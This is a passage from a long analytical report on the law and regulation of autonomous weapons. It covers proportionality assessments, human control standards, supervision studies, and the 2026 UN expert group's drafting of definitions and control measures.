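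This is too strict for some places, because a commander can reason from the worst case. If the greatest civilian harm that any strike in the area could cause would not be excessive even for the least valuable object that could match the profile, then every strike there is proportionate. On an empty stretch of sea, the possible harm is close to zero everywhere, but a single block of flats in the area can be enough to fail this test.

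Averaging the expected harm across all possible strikes would not be enough. Suppose the launcher is equally likely to be in any of ten places, and a strike would kill no civilians at nine of them and twenty at the tenth. The average is two deaths per strike, which a commander might think acceptable for a launcher. But one time in ten, the weapon would make a strike that the commander would never have approved if it had been considered separately. The ICRC rules this out by requiring every possible strike to be proportionate. It also counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of losing power or water, which makes the worst case much harder to work out in a city.

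Where the worst case fails, Sari sees three ways for the attacker to comply.

The weapon could report what it has found and let a person assess the strike. That person would need a working data link that carries enough of the weapon's sensor data to judge the surroundings. The assessment would also cause delays. If 40 weapons each report a target in the same minute and one operator spends 30 seconds on each, the last weapon waits 20 minutes for a decision, and a mobile launcher may have gone by then. The army would lose much of the speed and resistance to jamming that made autonomy attractive.

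Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems lack the sophistication to automate the proportionality assessment, which requires contextual and value-laden judgements. Better models could improve the estimate of civilian harm, but that harm must be compared with the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plans and on what has happened elsewhere in the battle since launch. A weapon that has lost contact with its headquarters cannot receive information about either.

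The third option is to have the weapon hold fire whenever it detects that civilians or civilian objects are at risk. This avoids the comparison and requires less of the technology, but Sari thinks it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. He adds that avoiding all risk to civilians may be feasible in some environments, but avoiding all risk to civilian objects is harder. In almost any inhabited place, there is a house, a car or a water tank within the blast radius.

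Holding fire also requires an exclusion profile, which has the weaknesses that Moyes described. A camera above a roof does not detect the family underneath it. If the weapon fails to detect them, it will strike, and nobody will have assessed whether their deaths were proportionate. The Harpy can verify its target easily because it relies on radar signals, but those signals contain no information about who is standing near the aerial, so a weapon with only that sensor could not hold fire for civilians.

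Having a person assess the strike once the target is known is the most reliable of the three options in places where civilians live. The delay this causes does the least harm when the target stays put for some minutes. Delay is most dangerous against incoming missiles, but a ship that fires at missiles over open water can usually pass the worst-case test in advance. The hardest case is a target that moves quickly through a populated area, because a person has too little time to assess the strike and the machine cannot assess it.

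### Who may make the legal judgement

The ICRC would not accept the second option even if the software were good. In its view, machines may perform technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, a judgement that "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The ICRC finds a precedent for making the legal judgements before activation in the CCW's protocol on mines. Under that protocol, several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

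The ICRC still wants users to be able to monitor the weapon after activation and deactivate it, so that they can cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It thinks the rules on precautions may require the commander to choose another weapon if using that weapon is feasible and would let a person step in before the strike and spare civilians.

Sari raises two objections. First, it is unclear where technical tasks end and legal ones begin. When a weapon checks whether a signal matches a library entry with the required level of confidence, it is gathering information and assessing how reliable that information is, and Article 57 requires both.

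Sari's second objection is that if only a person may make the legal judgement about a particular object, and only before activation, then nobody could ever make it, because at that point there is no particular object to judge. Every autonomous weapon would therefore be unlawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reach roughly that conclusion, because they think machines cannot exercise the discretion that the law requires. But the ICRC proposes to ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, so Sari concludes that it has to give up the claim that nobody may ever delegate legal judgements to a machine.

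The depot with six launchers shows that a middle position is possible. A person can judge before activation that everything the weapon could strike there is a lawful target, and that judgement covers each launcher without singling one out. A commander could rarely make such a judgement about the valley. The ICRC's position is therefore coherent, but only if it permits far fewer uses than its acceptance of some autonomous weapons might suggest.

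Other lawyers think that current law does not require human judgement on each target. Sari cites Tim McFarland, who finds no explicit requirement that people rather than software complete any step in targeting, and William Boothby, who calls Article 57 "agnostic" about who or what takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli, whom Moyes quoted as saying that the law is addressed only to human beings, still accepts that planners can be far from the strike in time and place if they define the parameters for the weapon's attacks and make sure it has the information to apply them.

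Sari broadly agrees with them. He argues that a weapon that holds fire when its confidence is too low gives effect to the presumption that doubtful objects are civilian. He thinks an attacker could, in some circumstances, leave all four elements to the machine, provided that it verifies targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But he reads the duty to do "everything feasible" as requiring people to verify a target themselves, other things being equal, if they could feasibly do so more reliably than the machine.

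Damian Copeland, another author Sari discusses, takes the opposite view of the wording, arguing that terms such as "doubt" clearly imply human thought, so a state may conclude that people have to apply those rules themselves. In 2016 Moyes made the stronger claim that people give up human agency with respect to the law when they program a machine to identify and attack military objectives.

The treaty's wording cannot settle this, because its drafters in the 1970s were not thinking about software that selects targets. The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" identifies who is responsible for a strike, but not who or what must compare a signal with a library.

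In both of Sari's worked cases, people decide before launch which categories are lawful and a machine matches objects to them, much like what the ICRC would accept for a radar. In practice, Sari requires the machine to verify objects to the standard the law sets for people, whereas the ICRC requires the commander to know the area well enough to rule out any unlawful match. The ICRC's test is safer for learned profiles, because their error rates can vary so much from place to place that a commander may not know whether the machine meets Sari's standard in a given attack.

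Governments have not chosen between these views. A June 2026 draft from the UN talks calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean that a person must make each assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it. In September, Turkey said for the record that it understood references to control and human judgement to create no new legal standard, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session.

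### How "identify" and "select" moved in and out of the UN drafts

The same uncertainty about who picks out the target has complicated the definition of an autonomous weapon. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), has repeatedly changed the verbs in its working definition. The table is based on Sari's account.

| Date | What the system does, in the group's wording |
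|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement of a target" |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage a target, or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage a target" |
| May 2025 | "select and engage a target" |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" |
| June 2026 | The same three verbs, with an exclusion for targets that people have determined themselves |

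The group's Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed "identify" in May 2025 because he thought that selecting a target included identifying it. Many delegations supported the shorter text. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could bring in weapons the group did not mean to cover. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations discussed a revised definition that September and, a day later, new wording from the ICRC, which defined identification as scanning the surroundings and matching a person or object against a predetermined target profile.

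The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) restored the word "identify" in December, but not its definition, which had referred to a target profile. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair added a subparagraph to address concerns that the word would narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon. The subparagraph clarified that a weapon can still count as autonomous if people have set the parameters of its targets in advance. Without it, a government could have argued that its weapon did not identify targets because its engineers had written the profile.

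Each added verb gives a government another way to keep a weapon outside the definition. When "and" joins all three, the definition covers a system only if it performs every function without human intervention. Suppose an operator approves every target the software proposes two seconds after it appears. If "select" means giving final approval, the operator selects the target and the weapon isn't autonomous, although the operator has verified nothing. But some delegations feared that wider wording would cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully.

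Delegations have added to the difficulty by using "identify" in what Sari finds are five ways: detecting that something is there, recognising one intended target, matching an object to a profile, defining the category before launch, and classifying an object as a lawful target. People always do some of this work, though machines can do part of it. Selection is also shared, because people choose the categories and the weapon selects the object. Sari therefore recommends returning to "select and engage", with "select" understood broadly, and asking which tasks people perform and which they leave to the system.

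He excludes mines from his idea of selection because he thinks a mine merely reacts to whatever disturbs it, without applying discriminating criteria or choosing between alternatives. But a threshold of 150 kg is a criterion, if a crude one, and a Harpy that dives at the first matching signal hasn't compared alternatives either. The ICRC more consistently counts both mines and the Harpy as autonomous weapons. The GGE has left mines to the CCW's existing protocol, so excluding them from its definition does not leave them unregulated.

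The June 2026 draft excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". In September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained that a particular formation the personnel have identified counts as a specific group, but a category within which the system chooses its targets does not. The American directive draws much the same line. The group he chairs then adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week.

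The Chair's explanation puts the boundary close to where Sari puts it, at the choice of the particular object, but difficulties remain. Suppose a commander saw a column of armoured vehicles an hour ago and sends a weapon after it, but the weapon's profile matches armoured vehicles in general. A government could argue that the definition does not cover the weapon because the commander has determined a specific group. Yet the weapon would strike any similar column it met first, so someone would still need to verify that it had found the right one.

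## Limits on area, duration and number of strikes

A commander who sends a weapon into a valley to look for rocket launchers can't say which vehicle it will strike, but can decide how much of the valley it searches, for how long, and how many times it may fire. These limits reduce what the weapon can encounter, which gives a person a realistic chance of finding out beforehand what is there, but they don't improve the target profile.

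The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with robotics experts, distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. A weapon that never malfunctions can still be unpredictable, because its surroundings trigger it. Limits on the task, the area and the time make the outcome easier to foresee, even if the weapon itself stays the same.

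### What each limit secures

The limit on area determines which people and objects the weapon could encounter at the start. A figure in square kilometres means little by itself, since a commander may know a large area of sea better than a small area of land, as Moyes noted in his 2016 paper for Article 36.

The limit on duration stops that knowledge from going out of date. Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs an area and finds no civilian vehicles. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers a kilometre a minute. If the photographs are 20 minutes old when the commander activates the weapon, and the weapon then searches for ten minutes, a car that was 30 km away when the drone took them could drive into the search. The commander therefore needs to know about traffic within this distance of the area's edge:

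speed × (age of the information + duration of the search)

If the search lasts six hours, the distance grows to 380 km. The commander's information ages as much during a minute of delay before activation as during a minute of searching, so a commander relying on last week's photographs could respect a ten-minute limit and still know very little. This is why Moyes's 2019 paper for Article 36 treats the timeliness of the judgement separately from the duration of the search. The commander's plans can also change in the meantime, if friendly troops advance into the area or the two sides agree a ceasefire.

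Limits of this kind go back to at least 1907, when states agreed on rules for naval contact mines. According to the ICRC, these rules required mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

Capping the number of strikes limits the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw. If a profile unexpectedly matches every local bus, a weapon limited to two strikes can destroy two buses, while one with no limit can keep striking until it runs out of ammunition. The cap has to cover the whole operation, because 50 weapons with two strikes each could still destroy 100 buses. A commander could also set the weapon to pause after its first strike until somebody has checked what it hit.

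The larger the warhead, the more a commander must know about the surroundings of each possible target. In a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 50 metres contains about 24 people on average. A circle with a radius of 5 metres contains about 0.24, because area shrinks with the square of the radius. Britain told the CCW meeting in March 2019 that new technology offered lower-yield, more precise weapons for use in towns. Such weapons would help bystanders, but not people in a car wrongly matched to the target profile. Moyes replied that states had set no clear upper limit on the explosive force of weapons that find targets by sensor. He doubted that anyone could set a maximum number of strikes or warhead size without being somewhat arbitrary, and preferred a general duty on commanders to understand and control both.

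Armies can also change what is in the area. The CCW's protocol on mines allows certain landmines only inside a marked perimeter, monitored by soldiers and protected by fencing or other means, "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians ...". In November 2006, 25 states supported the same approach for anti-vehicle mines. If a fence keeps civilians out, a commander can accept a cruder target profile, because the lorries and children that would match it are outside the area.

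But fences decay, and the soldiers watching them may have to flee while the mines still work. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, concludes that signs and fences ultimately failed to reduce the risk that landmines posed to civilians. Moyes adds that relying on them tends to make civilians responsible for staying away. Exclusion is safest when the weapon stops working well before anyone expects the fence to fail. It is also hard to use with a weapon that searches enemy territory, where the attacker can't put up a fence.

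### How large an attack can be

Legal judgement attaches to "an attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition gives no maximum area, duration or number of strikes. Moyes accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but argues that it must have some boundaries in space, time and purpose. His worry about autonomous weapons can be set out as follows:

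1. The law requires people to make a legal judgement about each attack.
2. An autonomous weapon can go from one target to the next across a wide area for a long time without a further human decision.
3. If the whole operation counts as one attack, a single approval covers every strike in it.
4. The wider and longer the operation, the less the person approving it knows about any particular strike.
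5. The duty to judge each attack would then survive on paper while protecting civilians less and less.

Suppose a general approves a week of autonomous strikes against an armoured division, expecting the overall civilian harm to be acceptable. One strike hits a tank beside a crowded clinic, a strike no commander would have approved on its own. If the law treated the whole week as a single attack, it could permit this strike because the expected total harm was acceptable. Moyes thinks stretching the term "attack" in this way would also weaken weapon reviews, because reviewers would be testing a weapon against rules whose central term the weapon had helped to expand.

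The reply is that the law has never fixed the size of an attack. Armies have long approved barrages of hundreds of shells and raids by dozens of aircraft in a single decision, and several states already assess military advantage across an attack as a whole. Moyes concedes that existing law doesn't straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on what an autonomous weapon may do. A critic therefore can't point to a rule that prohibits a search merely because it lasts six hours.

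This is right about the text, but the law still limits the size of an attack because it requires certain judgements, and an attack is too large if nobody has enough information to make them. Someone who approves 300 autonomous strikes may not know where any of them will land, whereas someone who approves a barrage of 300 shells knows roughly where they all will. The limit therefore depends on the place and the weapon, and could be much higher at sea than in a town.

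The ICRC's view that every strike is a separate attack, beginning at activation, also prevents many strikes from being merged into one attack. One reason to date the attack from activation, according to SIPRI, is that everyone in the area who fits the profile is then "directly endangered", even if no sensor has detected them yet. The phrase comes from a 1982 survey about mines. On another interpretation, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects something, but by then no person may be in a position to judge it. Under the ICRC's approach, a longer operation gives the commander more possible attacks to judge at activation, so the commander gains nothing by calling them all one attack.

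### The same munition over a desert and a suburb

Suppose a commander has a loitering munition with one warhead and a target profile for self-propelled guns. In tests, the profile matched 90% of these guns and one civilian vehicle in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the calculations use the earlier model of one launcher among many lorries.

In the first operation, the munition searches 20 square kilometres of empty desert for ten minutes. Scouts watch the two tracks into the area and report just before activation that both are clear. The commander allows for two civilian vehicles that the scouts may have missed. In the second operation, the munition searches 20 square kilometres of suburb from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. About 20,000 civilian vehicles are there at the start, and another 3,000 arrive every hour.

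| What the commander has to judge | Desert, ten minutes | Suburb, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles the munition could examine | Two at most | About 38,000 |
| Expected false matches if it examined them all | 0.0002 | 3.8 |
| How far away a driver could start and still arrive in time, at 60 km/h | 10 km | 360 km |
| Who would be near a strike | Probably only the gun's crew | Depends on the street and the hour |
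| Whether destroying a gun would still be useful | Almost certainly | Less certain as the day goes on |

The commander doesn't know where in the desert the guns are, or whether there are any. This does little harm, because almost anything the munition could strike there would be a gun, and a strike would have much the same effects anywhere in the area. There is still a risk that the scouts missed a herder's tent, or that a gun's crew is trying to surrender.

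If there is one gun in the suburb, the munition has about a 23% chance of hitting it and a 77% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. These figures assume that the error rate measured in testing holds in the suburb. The commander can find out the average traffic and when schools close. But if school ends at three and the munition finds the gun at ten past, whether children are walking by depends on which street the gun is in, which nobody knew at ten in the morning.

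Cutting the suburban search to ten minutes would help with the school but not much with the 20,000 vehicles, which are there from the start. The commander could shrink the area to a single street that an observer can see from end to end, but by then the observer has more or less found the gun, and the commander could aim an ordinary weapon at it. Operating limits are most useful where the commander can know the whole area but doesn't know where the target is.

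The desert operation could last six hours if scouts kept watching the tracks and could call off the munition. Supervision, if it works, can partly replace a short time limit.

### How armed forces limit these weapons today

According to the ICRC's survey of current practice, armed forces use autonomous weapons mainly against military objects and away from civilians, and sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out. Crews can also cancel or suspend an attack by an active protection system, which shoots down rockets fired at a vehicle.

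SIPRI sorts existing practice into controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings, and controls through a human operator. People decide in advance where and how long a weapon may operate, what types of target it may strike and under what conditions. Some weapons deactivate or destroy themselves if they meet a situation they were not programmed for. Crews use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft away from an area where a defensive weapon is active. Robotic sentry guns can detect and track a target by themselves, but as of 2020 a person decided whether to fire. Most loitering munitions were also meant to have a human supervisor, who either received the weapon's sensor data or watched the area through a separate surveillance system.

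This is good evidence that armies can operate under strict limits, but weaker evidence that they will keep them, because most of these weapons defend a ship, a base or a vehicle. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets has to cover only the space around what it protects, so restricting it to a small area does not make it less useful. The same restriction would defeat the purpose of a weapon that an army buys to hunt for hidden launchers. The ICRC says that these limits are already loosening and that they do not work equally well everywhere.

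### Whether people can supervise and abort

According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a radio link. If any one of these is missing, the supervisor loses control. Jamming can cut the link, and a BONUS submunition completes its search in less than four seconds, which leaves no useful time to intervene. Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their purpose.

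Understanding is the hardest of the three to maintain. SIPRI reports that people are poor supervisors of autonomous systems because their attention wanders and the automation leaves them less aware of what is going on. They may trust a system too much and stop checking it, especially if it has been reliable or they have several to watch. They may also trust it too little, and SIPRI gives the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. When something goes wrong, they may be unable to catch up in time. After the Patriot accidents in 2003, a commander described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

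More staff would help, but a large group of drones would need many people. SIPRI cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. One drone with one payload therefore needs three people, and 40 such drones need 81. An army that wanted autonomous drones so that it could use fewer operators would be unlikely to accept that.

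The most relevant recent experiment, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave them advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

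In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the source of the advice had been extensively tested, which suggests they paid attention to how much trust it deserved.

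Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may reduce over-reliance on AI. Their comparison can't establish this, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with. The cadets scored 77% in practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret because the number of rounds implies that it includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

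The experiment tested supervision under fairly easy conditions. Participants judged one aircraft at a time, for a few minutes, and gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Someone supervising a weapon usually sees the machine's match first, perhaps after hours in which nothing happened. Kahn and colleagues did not measure failures to act when a system gives no warning. They cite a review that found more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Supervisors could therefore be least attentive when a weapon makes very few false matches.

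People may not notice when an AI system becomes less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI system whose reliability declined during the experiment. Only six mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. Half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but they were no better at noticing (eight of 24, against ten of 24 in the other group). Diagnosis differs from targeting and the groups were small, but a weapon's reliability could decline in much the same way as it flies from open country into a town. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), which is closer in subject, reports excessive trust in unreliable AI advice in two experiments that used decisions about drone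 strikes.

Time pressure makes supervision harder. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) warns that a fighter pilot in a rush might overlook a civilian aircraft on a list of targets rapidly supplied by an accompanying drone. The supervisor may also depend on the system for the information needed to overrule it. In a scenario from *Who is controlling whom?*, an AI system chooses where to bring down a drone that may be carrying a bomb, and an operator can veto the choice. But the same system supplies the alternatives, so if its population data is wrong, both its choice and the alternatives may be bad.

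The power to abort is worth having because it can stop some wrong strikes that nothing else would. But it is a poor reason to allow a larger area or a longer search, since people supervise worst in the long, busy or monotonous conditions these produce. SIPRI also holds that in most situations a supervisor can't be the only safeguard.

### Where the standards for control disagree

This debate has three competing accounts of human control. They lead to the same conclusion about a crew that switches on a missile defence gun over open water for ten minutes, but differ on who must know what when a weapon searches for its targets.

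Meaningful human control, as Moyes set it out in 2016, requires:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place
- timely human judgement, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability, including for the people who produce the weapon and the information

Many people can supply the information, but Article 36 insists in its paper that an understanding of the aim, the weapon and the place must come together at some point, so that someone can make an informed judgement. Moyes prefers "meaningful" to "appropriate" partly because it sets a general standard, whereas what is appropriate varies with context.

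Under the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", commanders and officials decide how much judgement a particular weapon and operation need, and the directive sets no minimum that applies everywhere. This flexibility suits autonomous weapons, which include both ship defences and drones that hunt for targets, but it also means that two commanders could reach very different conclusions about how much judgement the same operation needs and both claim to have met the standard.

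Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, starts from how armed forces work. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. In a blog post for the ICRC (2018), she questioned the assumption that an operator who directly handles a weapon has such control. For example, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target and relies on coordinates, intelligence and legal advice from other people. Control in such a mission is shared by everyone who plans, checks and carries it out. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

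Suppose testers have measured a weapon's error rates thoroughly and planners have spent a month studying a plain of 400 square kilometres. Headquarters authorises strikes anywhere on it. A lieutenant who has seen none of this work then activates the weapon for twelve hours. The operation fails Moyes's standard unless somebody with current information makes the judgement at the time of activation. It could pass the American standard if senior commanders thought this level of judgement was appropriate and the weapon kept to the area and period they intended. It could also pass under an account that spreads control across the organisation, because the month of planning would count as part of the control.

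SIPRI accepts that control is spread across many people, but says that work at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use. That seems right for the plain, because the lieutenant can't learn from the planners' survey, however good it is, who has driven onto the plain since they finished it.

The Tornado accident shows why it helps to look beyond the operator. An American crew decided to fire, so control existed if it means only that an operator made the decision. Ekelhof's approach also considers the people who wrote the broad criteria, designed the training and failed to load the identification codes. The Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar argument about an imaginary autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants. The public asks whether the operator had control, but it should also ask about the designers and the planner who had authorised strikes in remote areas.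 The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer" who can influence the weapon only in ways that its design allows.

The Tornado case would also fail Moyes's standard, since the crew lacked accurate information. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that Moyes's arguments never required physical control over the weapon, and describes human control broadly as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. Moyes and Ekelhof are therefore closer than the slogans suggest. They differ most over cases where each person in a long chain has done a reasonable job but no one has put the results together. For example, testers know the error rates, planners know the roads, and the lieutenant knows that a market opened this morning. Unless one of them has all three pieces of information before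 activation, nobody can tell that the weapon should not be launched.

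## Proposed international rules on target profiles

A treaty could require whoever activates the weapon to first know the target profile's error rates and what is in the area, such as roads or a morning market. It could also forbid some target profiles, so that no commander has to judge them under pressure. The main proposals differ in which profiles they would forbid and how much they would let each army decide.

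### Article 36's two bans

In its policy note of November 2019, Article 36 sketched a treaty covering autonomous weapons in Moyes's broad sense. Within that category it would ban:

- profiles that identify people as targets
- profiles too complex for a commander to control, either because machine learning has produced conditions the commander doesn't know, or because the profile changes in use without a person's approval

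Users of all other weapons in the category would have to understand what the profile matches besides the intended targets and what kind of force the weapon applies. They would have to limit the area and duration of use enough to make a real legal judgement, make that judgement close to the time of the search, and set the number of strikes. Article 36 also asked governments whether they would accept a rule against using a weapon that targets both certain civilian objects and certain military ones where the two are mixed. Under that rule, a weapon whose profile matches both civilian and military lorries could not be used in a town.

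The best argument for these bans is that they move the decision to a time when people can make it properly. A lieutenant can't examine a model with 304 million parameters, so he or she couldn't fulfil a duty to understand it. But engineers and reviewers have months to test a profile before any army buys it. The broad scope also helps, because a government couldn't avoid the duties by calling its weapon merely "automated".

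The ban on learned profiles can be read in two ways. It applies where commanders "do not know the actual characteristics" that will trigger the weapon. Read literally, this covers almost every neural network, however well tested. But Article 36 explains in brackets that such commanders cannot assess whether conditions that produce false matches are present. On that reading, a learned profile would be acceptable if tests had shown what else it matches. The second reading is better because it addresses the harm that false matches cause. It is also harder to enforce, because governments could argue for years about whether the tests were good enough, whereas an inspector can tell whether a profile is learned.

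### The ICRC's limits on targets and settings

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would let the rest target only objects that are military objectives by nature, and would limit the area, duration and scale of their use.

Better recognition can't replace the restriction on targets, because an object can stop being a lawful target. In the ICRC's latest example, a bus that has carried soldiers goes back to civilian use before the strike.

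The ICRC has tried to show that its proposed limits are practical. At the expert group's session in September 2026, its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate added that the limits set no maximum area or duration and reflect what armies already do. Having no fixed maximum makes it easier to apply the same rules to a ship's gun and a loitering munition. It also means that one army could choose a duration of ten minutes and another ten days, and both could say they had set a limit.

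### The case for relying on existing law

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules. JURIST reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of control, according to an automatic transcript from the UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

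A good argument for their position is that existing law already forbids an attack that the commander can't direct at a military objective, however the weapon matches its targets. The law therefore also covers kinds of profile that nobody has invented yet. A ban based on how engineers built a profile could forbid a learned profile that matches one lorry in 10,000 and permit a crude heat profile that matches every lorry. If the learned profile would replace an artillery barrage, the ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Russia similarly says that autonomous weapons can reduce humanitarian harm.

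Other states, not all of which share the American view of a treaty, have raised related practical objections. Singapore objected to wording under which people would remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because an air defence crew may have only seconds to respond. Canada argued that the right measures depend on context, so a state should not have to apply all of them every time. Israel said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously.

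The weakness of relying on existing law is that each government applies it to its own weapons, and governments can reach different conclusions. Germany and Italy disagreed even on how to classify the same mine. Governments could disagree even more easily about a target profile, because outsiders rarely get to test one. A government can also abandon "good practice" whenever it wants.

An American president can order a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 without consulting anyone abroad, as happened in June 2026. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on findings by the *Washington Post*. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version known to be public. Several of its provisions resemble safeguards that American diplomats had just helped to remove from the UN text, according to the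 same report.

Other parts of American policy are changing too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved such rules, though its vote does not make them law. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported in December that the Pentagon was going ahead with its new command.

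### The text the expert group adopted

The CCW's expert group spent three years looking for wording that all of these governments could accept. In the Chair's draft of 5 June 2026, subparagraph 1A covered the setting of target categories, and paragraphs 11 and 12 covered human judgement and control. A July draft and several September revisions renumbered and reworded these provisions, and the group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September.

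Paragraph 25 now contains the characterisation of an autonomous weapon. The United Nations transcript shows that, just before the group adopted it, the Chair recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but had not adopted them. Relying on capability avoids the trouble that the word "designed" has caused in the Mine Ban Treaty.

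The former subparagraph 1A is still part of the same paragraph, so a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have given it only a category of target, such as "artillery", but not if they have sent it to attack a particular battery. Writing a target profile therefore does not count as choosing a target, which helps anyone who wants rules on profiles.

The two halves of the paragraph are hard to reconcile, however. A munition that can search for any artillery piece keeps that capability even when its crew sends it after one particular battery. In that case, the characterisation seems to cover the munition because of its capability but also to exclude it because of the crew's choice. The Chair's instruction to read the sentences together does not settle which half prevails.

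The provisions on people changed more. Earlier drafts called for "human judgement and control", and in September the Chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the old wording could suggest that a human keeps control over the weapon as it operates. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses. Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended putting "human" before both nouns. Under the adopted wording, a government can argue that software limits count as control as long as a person exercised judgement at some stage, possibly months before the attack.

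The draft that delegates debated that week also listed measures of control. People would be able to limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of the operation. Only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and there would be a way to deactivate it. Delegates disagreed about how binding the list was. According to the UN transcript, the ICRC called the measures a minimum that every autonomous weapon needs, Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations, and Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could turn safeguards into options. The ICRC and several states also wanted to restore an earlier draft's reference to the number of engagements.

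On the last day, the United States and Russia secured further cuts to the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the main ones. The cuts removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethical considerations, and to design and development. They also narrowed the report's scope from international law in general to the law of armed conflict, which leaves out the human rights rules that would matter most if police used these weapons.

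Another deleted provision would have had people review AI-identified military targets before an attack, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). How much was lost depends on what "targets" meant. If it meant every object the weapon found, no autonomous weapon could have complied, because a person would have to step in before each strike. If it meant targets on a list that software had drawn up before the mission, the provision would have added little to what careful armies already do.

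### What the text leaves open about profiles

The cuts matter most for learned profiles. The July draft required weapons to be explainable as well as predictable and reliable. During the September session, the Chair weakened a requirement to ensure understanding to a requirement that the system can be understood, saying that understanding itself is hard to guarantee (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, the second of two transcripts with this title). When he presented the adopted report a week later, he still described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

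That wording is useful because it concerns effects, and a commander needs to know what a profile will match in a given place more than which features it relies on. But it does not specify who must be able to understand those effects. If it is enough for an engineer at the manufacturer to understand them, the requirement could be met even if the commander does not.

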